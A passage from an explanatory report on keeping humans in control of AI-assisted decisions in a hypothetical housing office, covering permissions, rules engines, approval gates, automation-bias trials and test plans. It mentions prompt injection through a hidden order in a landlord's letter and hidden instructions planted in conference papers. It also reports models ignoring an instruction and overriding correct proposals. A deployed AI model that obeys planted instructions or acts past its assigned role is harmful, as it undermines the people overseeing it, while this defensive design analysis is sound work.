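
The entries in the last two rows barely change because those tests classify a system or a use of it, and one officer's diligence in a single case doesn't change the classification. The European and British tests depend much more on what happened in the individual case, although the general pattern also matters under SCHUFA.

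The consequences also differ. If the refusal is solely automated, the office in the EU country has broken the law unless an exception applies, most likely a national law authorising such decisions. The British office must provide the safeguards and, because of the hospital letter, may also have to meet the stricter conditions for health data. The American agency must treat its tool as high-impact, but that alone doesn't make the refusal unlawful.

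A job description that names an officer as the decision-maker establishes only her formal authority. An office that wants to fall outside Article 22 therefore needs evidence of what its officers do with summaries.

### When a statement to the public is enough

In all these cases, an institution decides something about a person, but an output can also have consequences because a member of the public believes it and acts. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight. The site's chatbot suggested that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability* reports that airline staff later said customers could not do this. Moffatt claimed the $880 difference in price.

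In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, finding that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate (CTV News, *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*). The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called "a remarkable submission". Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, explains that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers. The tribunal also found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer and would not otherwise have flown at the last minute.

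The chatbot had no authority to grant a refund, and the staff who did refused. By the criteria in the earlier table, it had only reported a rule, yet its answer cost the airline money. No employee had to approve the answer first, because the customer acted on it by buying a ticket.

The case is a limited precedent because it came from a small-claims tribunal, whose decisions don't bind other courts, and concerned a business and its customer. It's also unclear whether the chatbot used AI, but the tribunal's reasoning would apply equally to a language model because it was based on the airline's responsibility for its own website.

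Suppose the housing office opens its assistant to tenants, and the assistant wrongly tells one of them that she can claim up to six months late. She waits four months, and an officer correctly backdates her claim by only three. In many legal systems, a mistaken statement can't entitle her to a benefit that the law doesn't allow, so the officer's decision might stand. She might still seek compensation for the month she lost by waiting, and the assistant's lack of access to the payments system would be no defence.

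## Which designs stop model output from taking effect by itself?

If the assistant has no access to the payments system, a wrong answer can't change a tenant's rent support unless a person or another program acts on it. This can't help a tenant who has already acted on the answer herself. The housing office can put several barriers of this kind between the model's output and its effects, most of them from ordinary accounting and computer security.

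### What the assistant's account can do

The simplest barrier is a read-only account, which lets the assistant open the rulebook and the current case file but not save, send or delete anything. If the model writes "Backdating refused", or follows an order hidden in a landlord's letter, the case record doesn't change. Read-only access doesn't keep secrets out of the model's answers or prevent an officer from relying on a bad summary.

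If the office wants the assistant to enter drafts in the case system, read-only access is too strict, and the office needs separate accounts for drafting and approving. The assistant's account can create an entry marked "draft", only an officer's account can change the mark to "approved", and the payments system ignores drafts.

This barrier no longer works if the assistant uses the officer's own login, because it then has all her powers. But its searches still have to follow her access rights. A temporary credential can meet both needs if it includes her permission to read but not to approve, and expires when she closes the case.

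A theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance shows why an institution's own AI tool should have few permissions. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report. The attackers took over an engineer's computer with malware hidden in a coding test for a fake job. On 20 October 2026 they used that computer and an internal AI tool to gain control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers, and took about $6.3 billion.

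The AI tool was only one step in the Binance hack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal points out that the other steps, including the use of an over-broad deployment permission, needed no AI. Still, an intruder who takes over a housing officer's computer can do whatever the assistant on it can do, whether that is reading one open file or approving payments.

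### Typed fields and ordinary rules

A model with read-only access still produces free text, which can contain a recommendation or an invented fact. The office can limit this by having the model fill in typed fields instead, each of which accepts only one kind of value, such as a date or a choice from a list. For a late claim, the model might enter the dates of a hospital stay, whether anybody else had authority to claim, and the page that supports each entry. The software would reject "probably in March" as a date, and the form would have no field for a comment such as "seems dishonest". However, a date field would still accept an incorrect date if it was a valid calendar date.

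The choices also need a "not found" option, so the officer can see that a question is unanswered and phone the tenant. Without that option, the model will probably enter "no" when the file doesn't show whether anyone else had authority to claim.

Once the fields hold the facts, the result doesn't have to come from a language model. A programmer can write paragraphs 14 and 15 of the rulebook as ordinary software, often called a rules engine:

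- If the tenant was in hospital on the deadline and nobody else had authority to claim, the office may backdate her support by the length of the delay, up to three months.
- If she was not in hospital, or somebody else had authority, it may not backdate under these paragraphs.
- If either fact is missing, the software gives no result and asks for it.

A rules engine always produces the same result from the same facts, and an auditor can test every branch. It would also have prevented the mistake over the tenant whose daughter could have claimed for her, because it gives no result until the officer has found out whether anybody else had authority.

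The software repeats any mistake its programmers made, and it is limited to what the rule settles. Paragraph 14 says the office *may* backdate, so the software can calculate the longest period allowed, but an officer has to decide whether to grant it. If the programmers turn "may" into "must", they make a decision that the rulebook left to the officers.

### Approvals, limits and appeals

When the office can't undo a step, software can hold it until a named person releases it. The office should hold both refusals and payments, because the tenant may have lost her home by the time it reverses a refusal, or spent an overpayment by the time it demands the money back. An approval step requires somebody to act, but it can't ensure that they look carefully first.

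Limits on amounts and rates reduce the damage when an approval fails. The payments software might require a second officer for any back payment above €1,000 and stop all back payments for the day once they total €10,000. Constantin reports that the Binance attackers took 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five online wallets within four minutes. A cap on transfers per hour can slow such a theft if it runs on a system the attackers don't control.

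Such limits don't stop small errors. An overpayment of €400 needs no second officer, and 25 of them a day would stay within the daily limit but cost the office €200,000 over 20 working days. Wrong refusals cost the office nothing, so a limit on money doesn't prevent them. The office could also cap daily refusals, so that when the cap is reached, the software pauses and a supervisor reads a sample of them.

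An appeal comes after the decision has taken effect. If it is to correct the model's errors, it should go to an officer who is new to the case and works from the original documents, without the model's summary or fields. The refusal letter should also state the facts behind the decision, such as "You left hospital on 1 March", because the tenant is the person most likely to notice a mistake in them. Appeals don't correct errors in the cases of tenants who give up, and hardly anyone appeals against receiving too much.

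### One late claim, from file to payment

The tenant whose hospital letter is on page 41 claimed on 10 April, five weeks after the 6 March deadline. Suppose the letter gives her hospital stay as 27 February to 11 March. Nobody else had authority to claim for her, and her support is €80 a week.

| Step | Who or what acts | What passes to the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Extract the facts | The model, with read-only access to the file | In hospital from 27 February to 11 March (page 41); other person with authority: "not found" |
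| 2. Confirm the facts | The officer, who reads page 41 and phones the tenant about the missing answer | The two dates and a "no", entered under the officer's name |
| **The model's text stops here, and the officers' authority begins** | | **Only the confirmed values go further** |
| 3. Apply the rule | The rules engine | The office may backdate by five weeks, worth €400 |
| 4. Decide | The officer, through an account the model can't use | Approval, with reasons |
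| 5. Pay | The payments software, after checking the limits | €400, and a letter from a fixed template that lists the facts |
| 6. Appeal, if the tenant disagrees | An officer new to the case, with the original file | The decision stands or changes |

After step 2, the process contains no text from the model, and even the letter comes from a template. If the office switched the model off, officers could fill in the fields themselves and the remaining steps would work as before. This is a useful check on any such design, because if a step can't run without the model, the model's output still has a direct effect there.

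### A wrong fact in a correct rule

Suppose the model misreads the scan and enters 1 March as the day the tenant left hospital. The software accepts the entry because 1 March is a real date, it falls after the date of admission, and the page number is right. The officer opens page 41, sees that it is a hospital letter, and clicks "confirm". The rules engine calculates that the tenant had been out of hospital for five days when the deadline passed. Paragraph 14 would not apply if that were true, so the engine correctly returns that result for the date it was given, and the officer refuses a tenant who was entitled to ask for €400.

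Every barrier worked as designed, and the model's text stopped at step 2. But the officer confirmed the model's incorrect date, so it passed to the later steps as a confirmed fact. The log should therefore keep both the model's value and the officer's. Otherwise, a supervisor who investigates later will find only a date entered under the officer's name and may conclude that she misread the letter herself.

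Small error rates add up over several fields. Suppose the model gets 2% of fields wrong, each claim has five fields, and the errors are independent. The share of claims with at least one wrong field is then

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

or 96 claims in every thousand. If officers correct nine out of ten wrong fields, 0.2% of fields remain wrong and the share of claims falls to 1 − 0.998⁵, about 1.0%. Some of those ten claims will have the right result anyway, because the wrong field didn't affect entitlement. The rules engine adds no errors to this total, but it doesn't remove any either.

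The office can strengthen the confirmation by hiding the model's answer at first. The officer types the date from page 41 herself, and the software compares it with the model's. If they differ, both dates are checked against the page again. The wrong date now gets through only if she makes the same mistake as the model. This takes longer than clicking "confirm", so the office might reserve it for the two or three facts that decide most claims. It won't catch errors in the letter itself.

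### What happens when a second model reviews the first

The housing office could also have a second model review and correct draft decisions, but the reviewer can also make correct decisions wrong. An evidence gate limits the reviewer's power by letting a recommendation take effect only if it comes with proof that software can check. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (September 2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of such a gate.

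The experiment used two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, and two sets of 96 invented tasks. Each task includes a proposal for one of seven options, and the reviewer can recommend another.

The spatial tasks represent people and policies as points, and the farther a policy is from a person, the worse it suits her. A policy is ruled out if it lies too far from one specially protected person. The best policy is the permitted one with the smallest weighted total distance from all seven people. In the portfolio tasks, the options are bundles of public projects. A bundle must stay within a budget and reach enough of a protected group, and the best permitted bundle has the largest total benefit.

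Each model reviewed three versions of every task. In one, the proposal was already the best option; in another, it broke a rule; and in the third, it was permitted but not the best. Broad override put the reviewer's recommendation into effect whenever software could read it. The gate did so only if the reviewer had correctly shown, with figures from the task, that the proposal broke a rule and the replacement didn't. Both procedures were applied to the same response, so any difference in the outcome came from the powers they gave the reviewer.

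For each model, broad review spoiled 85 of the 96 correct proposals on the spatial tasks, while the gate spoiled none. The table shows the gate's effect, relative to broad review, on the share of tasks that ended with the best option, in percentage points.

| Tasks and reviewer | Proposal was correct | Proposal broke a rule | Proposal was permitted but not the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, Qwen | +88.5 | 0.0 | −2.1 |
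| Spatial, Mistral | +88.5 | 0.0 | −6.3 |
| Portfolio, Qwen | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 |
| Portfolio, Mistral | +40.6 | 0.0 | −87.5 |

The design determines the direction of the effects in the first and last columns. A gate that allows only changes that fix rule violations can't spoil a correct proposal or improve a permitted one. The sizes of the effects depend on the reviewer. On the portfolio tasks, both models were good at finding better bundles, and the gate blocked nearly all of that benefit.

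Whether the gate helps overall depends on how often each kind of proposal occurs. The study adds up the effects, each multiplied by its prevalence:

Δ = π<sub>C</sub>δ<sub>C</sub> + π<sub>V</sub>δ<sub>V</sub> + π<sub>U</sub>δ<sub>U</sub>

Here π is the share of proposals of one kind and δ is the gate's effect on that kind. The letters C, V and U stand for correct proposals, violations of a rule, and permitted but suboptimal proposals. For Qwen on the spatial tasks, violations drop out because the effect on them is zero. If *p* is the correct share of the remaining proposals, the gate breaks even when

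88.5*p* − 2.1(1 − *p*) = 0

which gives *p* = 2.1 / (88.5 + 2.1), or 2.3%. The gate improves the results if more than 2.3% of the proposals that break no rule are already correct. The threshold is 6.6% for Mistral on the same tasks. On the portfolio tasks it rises to 46.2% for Qwen and 68.3% for Mistral.

The models also made their own proposals on the spatial tasks. Of the 82 Qwen proposals that broke no rule, eight (9.8%) were correct. This was well above the threshold, and the gate raised the share of best outcomes by 6.3 points. Of the 93 Mistral proposals that broke no rule, four (4.3%) were correct, which was below the threshold. The gate lowered the share of best outcomes by 2.1 points, although the margin of error was wide enough to include a gain.

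An institution may want the gate even where it lowers this score, because breaking a rule can be much worse than missing the best option. With equal numbers of the three kinds of proposal, the gate raised the share of rule-compliant portfolio outcomes by 28.5 percentage points for Qwen and 4.2 for Mistral. On the spatial tasks, the gains were 7.6 points for Qwen and 1.0 for Mistral.

A follow-up on 48 of the spatial tasks tested whether a better form could replace the gate. The reviewer now had to keep the proposal, replace it or escalate the case. Qwen kept all 48 correct proposals, but it also kept 19 of the 48 that broke the rule. Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals with worse ones, which the gate would have blocked. Neither model escalated any case in 288 reviews. An office therefore can't assume that a model will refer difficult cases to a person just because the form allows it.

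These figures do not predict results in a housing office. Both models are small and were compressed to run on one personal computer. The tasks were synthetic tables with seven options, and the software had the right answer to each. This makes proof unusually easy to check, and ordinary code could have picked the best option without any reviewer.

A quotation from a case file is weaker proof. The office might let a reviewing model challenge a refusal if it quotes a date from the file that falls on or after the deadline. Software can confirm that "11 March" appears on page 41, but it can't reliably tell whether that was the day the tenant left hospital or the day a doctor signed a medical letter. A challenge that passes this check should therefore hold the refusal letter and send the case to an officer, but not reverse the decision.

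### Keeping the language model at the interface

A stricter design keeps the language model out of the calculation. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, argue that for decisions based on numerical records, other software should do the reasoning, using the records themselves, and the language model should only turn a person's request into a query and explain the answer.

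Part of their argument is mathematical. If a description leaves out information, no model that sees only the description can recover it. Suppose a question has *m* possible answers and the description leaves η bits of uncertainty about which is right. Any model's error rate is then at least

(η − 1) / log₂(*m* − 1)

For example, a summary might leave 65 equally likely dates on which the tenant could have left hospital. The uncertainty is log₂ 65, about 6.02 bits, so a model of any size that works from this summary will get the date wrong at least 5.02 / 6, or 84%, of the time.

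This is a good reason to calculate entitlement from the file instead of a summary. It doesn't apply to a model that reads page 41 itself, as Vandeventer and colleagues partly accept. They also object that a language model's output can vary between runs and that nobody can trace a number in it back to particular records. They agree that when a language model passes a sum to a calculator, the calculator does the reasoning. For rent support, a short rules engine can be that calculator, without the large trained models they propose for banks and hospitals.

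*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026), the main evidence for these designs, describes a system for detecting intruders on computer networks. Ordinary software raises an alert when one machine makes about 25 logins within ten seconds. A neural network trained on login records then examines the connections around that machine and chooses between four kinds of look-up and a final verdict. The software blocks a verdict until the system has evidence from at least two sources. A language model writes an explanation for the security analyst.

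Vallabhaneni and colleagues tested the system on eight days of recorded network data from Los Alamos National Laboratory. It caught 87% of the attacks, and 91% of the events it flagged were real attacks. One earlier detector caught 99% of the attacks, but 86% of the events it flagged were real. The median time from the first suspicious login to a recommendation on the analyst's screen was 6.33 seconds. Writing the explanation took 60% of that time, while reading the network map and choosing an action took less than a fifth of a second.

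The system ran on recorded and synthetic data on a university computing cluster, with no live security team, although Vandeventer and colleagues call this a "deployed" test of their position. The test compared the system's accuracy with that of other specialised detectors, not with a version in which a language model made the choices. It therefore shows that the design can work, but not whether confining the language model made the system more accurate. The case for easier auditing is stronger, because the software records the network's state, the action, the version and the evidence for every decision. Vandeventer and both colleagues are affiliated with a company that develops the kind of system they recommend, and one of them, Wild, also co-wrote the paper on the detector.

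The language model isn't fully confined to the interface either. Look-ups run automatically, while irreversible actions, such as shutting down part of the network, need an analyst's approval. In one description, reversible actions such as quarantining an inbox take effect once a "critic" has checked the reasoning. This critic is itself a language model, so its output alone can release an action. Elsewhere, Vallabhaneni and colleagues write that a person must approve every change to the network. A buyer could resolve this discrepancy by asking for a list of every action the system can take and the account that releases each one.

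## Does human review keep the decision with the human?

The housing office's process for late claims relies on an officer to confirm the facts that the model took from the file and to decide whether to backdate. If she clicks "confirm" without reading page 41, the log will still show a human review. AHRQ, the US government's healthcare quality agency, warns that plans for AI in hospitals assume people will review its output effectively and consistently, an assumption that "does not always hold true".

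### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer can correct a wrong result only if she has enough time, information that didn't come from the model, the competence to judge the result, the power to reject it, and no penalty for rejecting it. If one of these is missing, the other four may not help much.

An officer with two minutes for each claim can read only the summary she is supposed to check. Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, says that reviewers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases (Hindi, 2025, *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*). *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to check independently. The office might therefore gain more from linking every fact in a summary to the page it came from than from adding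 a few minutes per case.

Giving reviewers time to investigate doesn't guarantee a better check. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (*Confirmation bias*, 2025) gave people long answers from GPT-4 and let them research the questions online. The participants became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. An officer who has just read "No reason on file" may likewise search the file for signs that this is true.

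Competence only partly protects reviewers from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The researchers had invented the suggestions and made the first ten correct to build trust. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Knowing about AI is a different skill from knowing the subject, and it may not be enough either. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), medical students who had heard a lecture on AI's limitations still didn't reliably tell helpful influence from harmful.

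The software, as well as the job description, has to give an officer the power to refuse a recommendation. If she can accept one with a single click but needs a written justification and a supervisor's signature to reject it, she will probably reject only the worst ones. Overriding the model can also carry an informal penalty, because an officer who turns out to be wrong can't blame the software as she could if she had followed it.

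Where reviewers have their own source of information, the model's influence may be small. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which doctors saw real patients themselves, some with the chatbot's help. A classifier did little better than chance at telling the notes of doctors who had that help from the notes of those who didn't. Diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans didn't differ significantly between the two groups either. These results are good evidence against wholesale copying, but they wouldn't reveal a handful of cases in which one missing fact changed the treatment.

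### Green's case against oversight rules

Many policies require a person to oversee an algorithm without requiring evidence that the person can do it. Green surveyed 41 of these policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022) and found two flaws. The first is that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies expect. They follow bad advice, override good advice, and often can't tell the two apart.

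The second flaw follows from the first. An agency that would never let a faulty tool decide alone may buy it because an official will sign each result, so the rule legitimises the tool. The public gets a false sense of security, as Kingsland's residents might from their city manager's assurance that every ordinance gets human review. When something goes wrong, the supplier can say that its tool only gives advice, and the agency can blame an official who had little chance of catching the error.

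Green would put the burden of proof on the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human review works. The public would have to review and approve these justifications before the agency could adopt the tool.

People can sometimes oversee algorithms, and Green discusses some of the evidence for this. Staff who screen reports of child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were more likely to override a risk score when it was wrong. They also had the caller's report, so they could notice when a score didn't fit. Much of the older evidence concerns scores of this kind, which a reviewer can't easily check. An officer can check a statement like "No reason on file" against the file, but she has to open the file to do so.

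Green's alternative may have the same weakness he describes. A city council can approve a technical dossier as mechanically as an officer approves a refusal, and its approval would then give the same false security.

A more basic reply is that imperfect review is better than none. If officers catch 30 of every 100 wrong refusals, 30 tenants keep support they would have lost. Whether the rule helped overall depends on what the office would have done without it. If the office would have used the tool anyway, the rule helped those 30. If it would have rejected the tool as too unreliable, the rule harmed the other 70, minus the number officers would have wrongly refused on their own. Green's argument is persuasive in the second case and much weaker in the first.

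His demand for evidence holds either way, because an office can't know that its officers catch 30 of every 100 errors unless it tests them. Trials with language models have begun to produce such figures, mostly in medicine.

### Forty-four physicians and three planted errors

In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan tested whether a language model's mistakes would mislead doctors. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, all 44 participants had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual medical references. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

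Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group.

These averages understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's recommendations were sound. If the errors lowered scores only on the three flawed cases, the average loss on those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. If the others lost nothing, those who consulted it lost roughly 40 points on a flawed case. Wrong recommendations lowered scores despite the physicians' training, but the trial can't show whether the training helped, because all of them had it.

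The gap may not be due to automation bias, because wrong information could have the same effect whatever its source. A doctor misled by a colleague's mistaken opinion would also score lower. The trial can't rule this out because it had only two groups and both received recommendations from ChatGPT, according to its registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*.

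To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need to give other physicians the same recommendations, right and wrong, in the same words, but attribute them to a human colleague. Suppose wrong recommendations lowered scores by 14 points when attributed to a model and by 10 when attributed to a colleague. Then 4 points would be due to the source and 10 to the wrong information. If scores fell by 14 points in both cases, automation bias would explain none of the effect.

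A group with no recommendations would also show whether the flawed ones did harm or just failed to help. In an earlier Pakistani trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, physicians scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% with conventional resources alone. In the later trial, the group given flawed recommendations scored 73.3%, so recommendations that were wrong half the time may still have been better than none. But the two trials had different participants and perhaps different cases, so this comparison is only suggestive.

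When officers wrongly refuse a tenant, the office should find out why, because the remedy depends on the cause. Warnings about the software might help if officers trust software too much, but if they trust any confident note, including a colleague's, the office needs a better way to check the facts.

### Warnings in red, orange and green

Researchers at the same university then tested warnings as a remedy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, plus a coloured signal and an accuracy rating for each recommendation. For both groups, the recommendations in three of the six cases contained planted errors.

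The trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences explains how the signal's colour was set. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself each rated their confidence in the recommendation. The signal was red if their average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher than that but below 100%, and green only if all three models were completely confident.

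The physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The warnings probably helped, but the true gain could range from trivial to large. It can't be compared directly with the 14 points lost in the earlier trial, because that trial used a different model and compared flawed recommendations with error-free ones.

The physicians received both warnings together, so an institution can't tell whether it needs the colours, the accuracy figure or both. The average over six cases also doesn't show whether the physicians got better at rejecting wrong recommendations, at using right ones, or both.

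The planted errors may have been unusually easy for the three models to detect, because GPT-5.1 would probably not have made the mistakes that a researcher inserted. With a real mistake, GPT-5.1 would be rating its own reasoning, and the other two models may well share the misunderstanding that caused it. If a shared error got a green light, an officer could check the recommendation less carefully than if there were no light.

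Half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, which makes warnings look more useful than they would be in most offices. Suppose the signal turns red for 80% of wrong summaries and 10% of right ones. If half of all summaries are wrong, 89% of red lights are justified. If only 5% are wrong, 1,000 summaries produce 40 justified red lights and 95 false alarms, and 10 wrong summaries get no red light. Officers who find nothing wrong in about seven of every ten summaries marked red may start to ignore the signal.

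The warnings do not clearly return the decision to the physician either. If she scrutinises red recommendations and accepts green ones, three models determine where she applies her judgement. That may be a sensible use of her time, but she has little effective authority over the green cases.

### A rule that reserves judgement for people

A simpler approach is to forbid using a model for judgement. ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences, tried this in 2026 with 24,661 submitted papers. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, studied two policies for its reviewers. The strict policy banned language models. The looser one allowed reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge a paper or draft a review. The looser policy resembles the housing assistant's scope, which allows the assistant to write a summary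 but not to answer whether a tenant should get support.

In an anonymous survey afterwards, many reviewers admitted breaking the rules. Of those under the ban, 22.5% said they had used a model. Under the looser policy, 36.5% reported at least one forbidden use, such as brainstorming feedback or identifying a paper's strengths and weaknesses. The true rates may be higher, because the survey relied on people to admit breaches and excluded those the conference had already caught. Only about 7% of reviewers took part, so the sample could also be unrepresentative in other ways.

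The organisers had hidden instructions in the papers covered by the ban, telling any language model that read them to include two telltale phrases in its output. The phrases exposed only about 1.5% of the reviews. Reviewers who admitted doubtful use commonly cited workload, time pressure and uncertainty about what was allowed. One said the model had sometimes influenced a final judgement. Similarly, a rule that reserves judgement for officers is most likely to fail on the days when they have the most files.

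Decisions barely differed between the policies. Among papers whose authors would accept either policy, the organisers randomly moved 10% to the ban. The conference accepted 27.0% of these papers, which had an average review score of 3.31 on a scale from one to six, and 26.5% of the rest, which averaged 3.32.

This does not show that using a model has no effect. The organisers randomly assigned policies, not use, and plenty of reviewers under the ban used a model while some under the looser policy didn't. Papers under the looser policy could also have reviewers who were themselves under the ban. If a policy changes scores only by changing whether reviewers use a model, the average effect of use on the reviewers who changed their behaviour is

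effect of use = effect of assignment / difference in the share who used a model

The organisers randomly assigned some reviewers to each policy. A second comparison in the experiment used the 940 papers with reviews from both groups. Scores averaged 0.002 points higher under the looser policy, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.067 to 0.071. In the survey, 91.5% of reviewers under the looser policy and 22.5% under the ban reported using a model, a difference of 69 percentage points. Dividing the interval's upper limit by this difference (0.071 / 0.69) gives a rough upper limit of 0.10 points for the effect of model use on scores.

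However, software for detecting AI-written text classified 48.2% of reviews under the ban as human-written and 35.4% under the looser policy, a difference of only 12.8 percentage points. Dividing by this difference instead gives an upper limit of about 0.55 points, which could easily decide whether a borderline paper is accepted. Neither divisor is reliable, because the survey depends on honest answers and the software can't detect whether somebody used a model only to understand a paper.

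Even a precise figure would mostly describe polishing and explanation, the most common uses, and wouldn't show what happens when a model supplies the judgement. An average can also hide opposite changes, since using a model might lead reviewers to accept one weak paper and reject one good one. Equal acceptance rates therefore don't mean equally good decisions, although human reviewing is itself a modest standard. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at another conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw.

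### Four ways to organise a review

An office that can't rely on a rule alone can change the order and content of the review itself.

| Design | How the housing office could use it | Evidence with language models |
|---|---|---|
| Judging first | The officer records her own finding before the model's appears. | One randomised trial, with no clear difference in overall accuracy |
| Giving reasons | The model explains its answer or argues both sides, or the officer explains hers. | Several experiments, with mixed results |
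| Second reader | Another officer decides the case separately. | Apparently no trial yet |
| Sampling | A supervisor decides a random share of finished cases again from the original files. | Apparently no trial yet |

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that, in older research, asking people to decide before they saw a recommendation reduced over-reliance. It also leaves a record of their own judgment, which is useful because counting how often people accept a model's answers can't separate reliance from cases where they would have reached the same answer anyway. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes this problem. If the officer has already entered "in hospital, page 41", the office knows what she thought before the model could influence her.

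The trial with a language model was less encouraging. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American physicians written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who saw the model's analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered before seeing it and could then revise scored 82%, up from 75% for their initial answers. The difference between the two groups' final scores was 3.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the physicians who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

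These results don't refute the case for judging first, which is meant to help when the model is wrong. The trial wasn't designed to measure that. The researchers planted no errors, and people who closely follow a model that is usually right will tend to score well. The trial was also too small to detect a difference much below ten points.

In the trial, physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the model along with the case, and the model partly repeated them, even though Everett and colleagues had instructed it to ignore them. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, compared with 3% when the model had. The housing office therefore shouldn't rely on telling the model to ignore the officer's answer. It can run the model on the file before the officer starts and hide the result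 until she has entered her own answer.

A milder version has the model comment on a person's draft instead of offering its own answer. Kim and colleagues summarise a study of more than 20,000 reviews for the 2025 ICLR conference, in which 27% of the reviewers who received automated feedback revised their reviews. Evaluators who didn't know which reviews had received feedback found the revised ones more informative. For a late claim, the model's comment might be "Did you check whether anybody else had authority to claim?", and the officer would answer it.

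A model's explanations can help reviewers or mislead them. Older research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is much easier than doing the task alone. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a study of radiology cases, an explanation of the model's reasoning helped physicians find and correct its errors. A reason is much easier to check when it cites a specific page than when it is a general claim such as "the tenant's account seems inconsistent".

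The model can also argue for both possible answers. Recchia and colleagues tested 192 people on questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. Reading arguments for each side made participants more accurate when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. An office might still prefer this method if a wrong refusal is much worse than a wrong award, and could then use it only before a refusal.

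Asking the officer for reasons makes her think about the answer rather than read more text. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that questions designed to make users reason about a model's answers help them recognise flawed claims. It also notes that people tend to give lower ratings to measures that slow them down, so an office shouldn't choose a design by asking which one officers like. In a free-text box, an officer can simply repeat what the assistant gave her. Officer 27's reason for backdating only repeated the paragraph that the assistant had cited. It is better to ask for something the model hasn't supplied, such as the date of the latest letter in the file.

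How many errors a second officer catches depends partly on what she reads. If each officer misses 40% of errors and their misses are independent, both will miss 16%. But suppose both start from the same summary, and the second misses 80% of the errors the first missed. Then 32% get through, for twice the work. The second officer should therefore work from the original file without seeing the first officer's decision. The office could reserve this second review for refusals or large payments.

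Sampling takes less work than reviewing every case but protects fewer people. If the model overlooks scanned letters and this spoils 2% of cases, a supervisor who carefully decides 100 random cases again has an 87% chance of finding at least one spoiled case, since 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87. The office can then fix the fault for all future cases. A tenant who was already refused and whose file was not sampled is helped only if the office also goes back through its earlier refusals.

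## How can scope, retrieval and logging be tested?

Officers will miss some of the assistant's errors, so the housing office needs to know how many reach them. It should decide what counts as failure before it runs any tests, because a manager who has already announced a launch date can usually find a reason to accept a disappointing score.

### A test plan on one page

| | Scope | Retrieval | Logging |
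|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The assistant answers at most 5% of out-of-scope requests and refuses at most 3% of legitimate ones. | At least 90% of questions about the rules get a correct and complete answer. | A supervisor can reconstruct at least 95% of past cases from the records. |
| Test set | 200 out-of-scope requests and 400 routine questions | The same 400 routine questions, with reference answers that two officers have agreed | 60 past cases, picked at random |
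| Measure | Out-of-scope requests answered; routine questions refused | Answers that match the reference answer and leave nothing out | Cases in which the supervisor recovers every field |
| Pass mark | At most 4 of the 200 answered and 6 of the 400 refused | At least 372 of the 400 | All 60 |
| Response to failure | Change the prompt or guardrail and test again with new requests | Find out whether the search or the model was at fault, and delay the launch | Repair the log before the assistant handles more cases |

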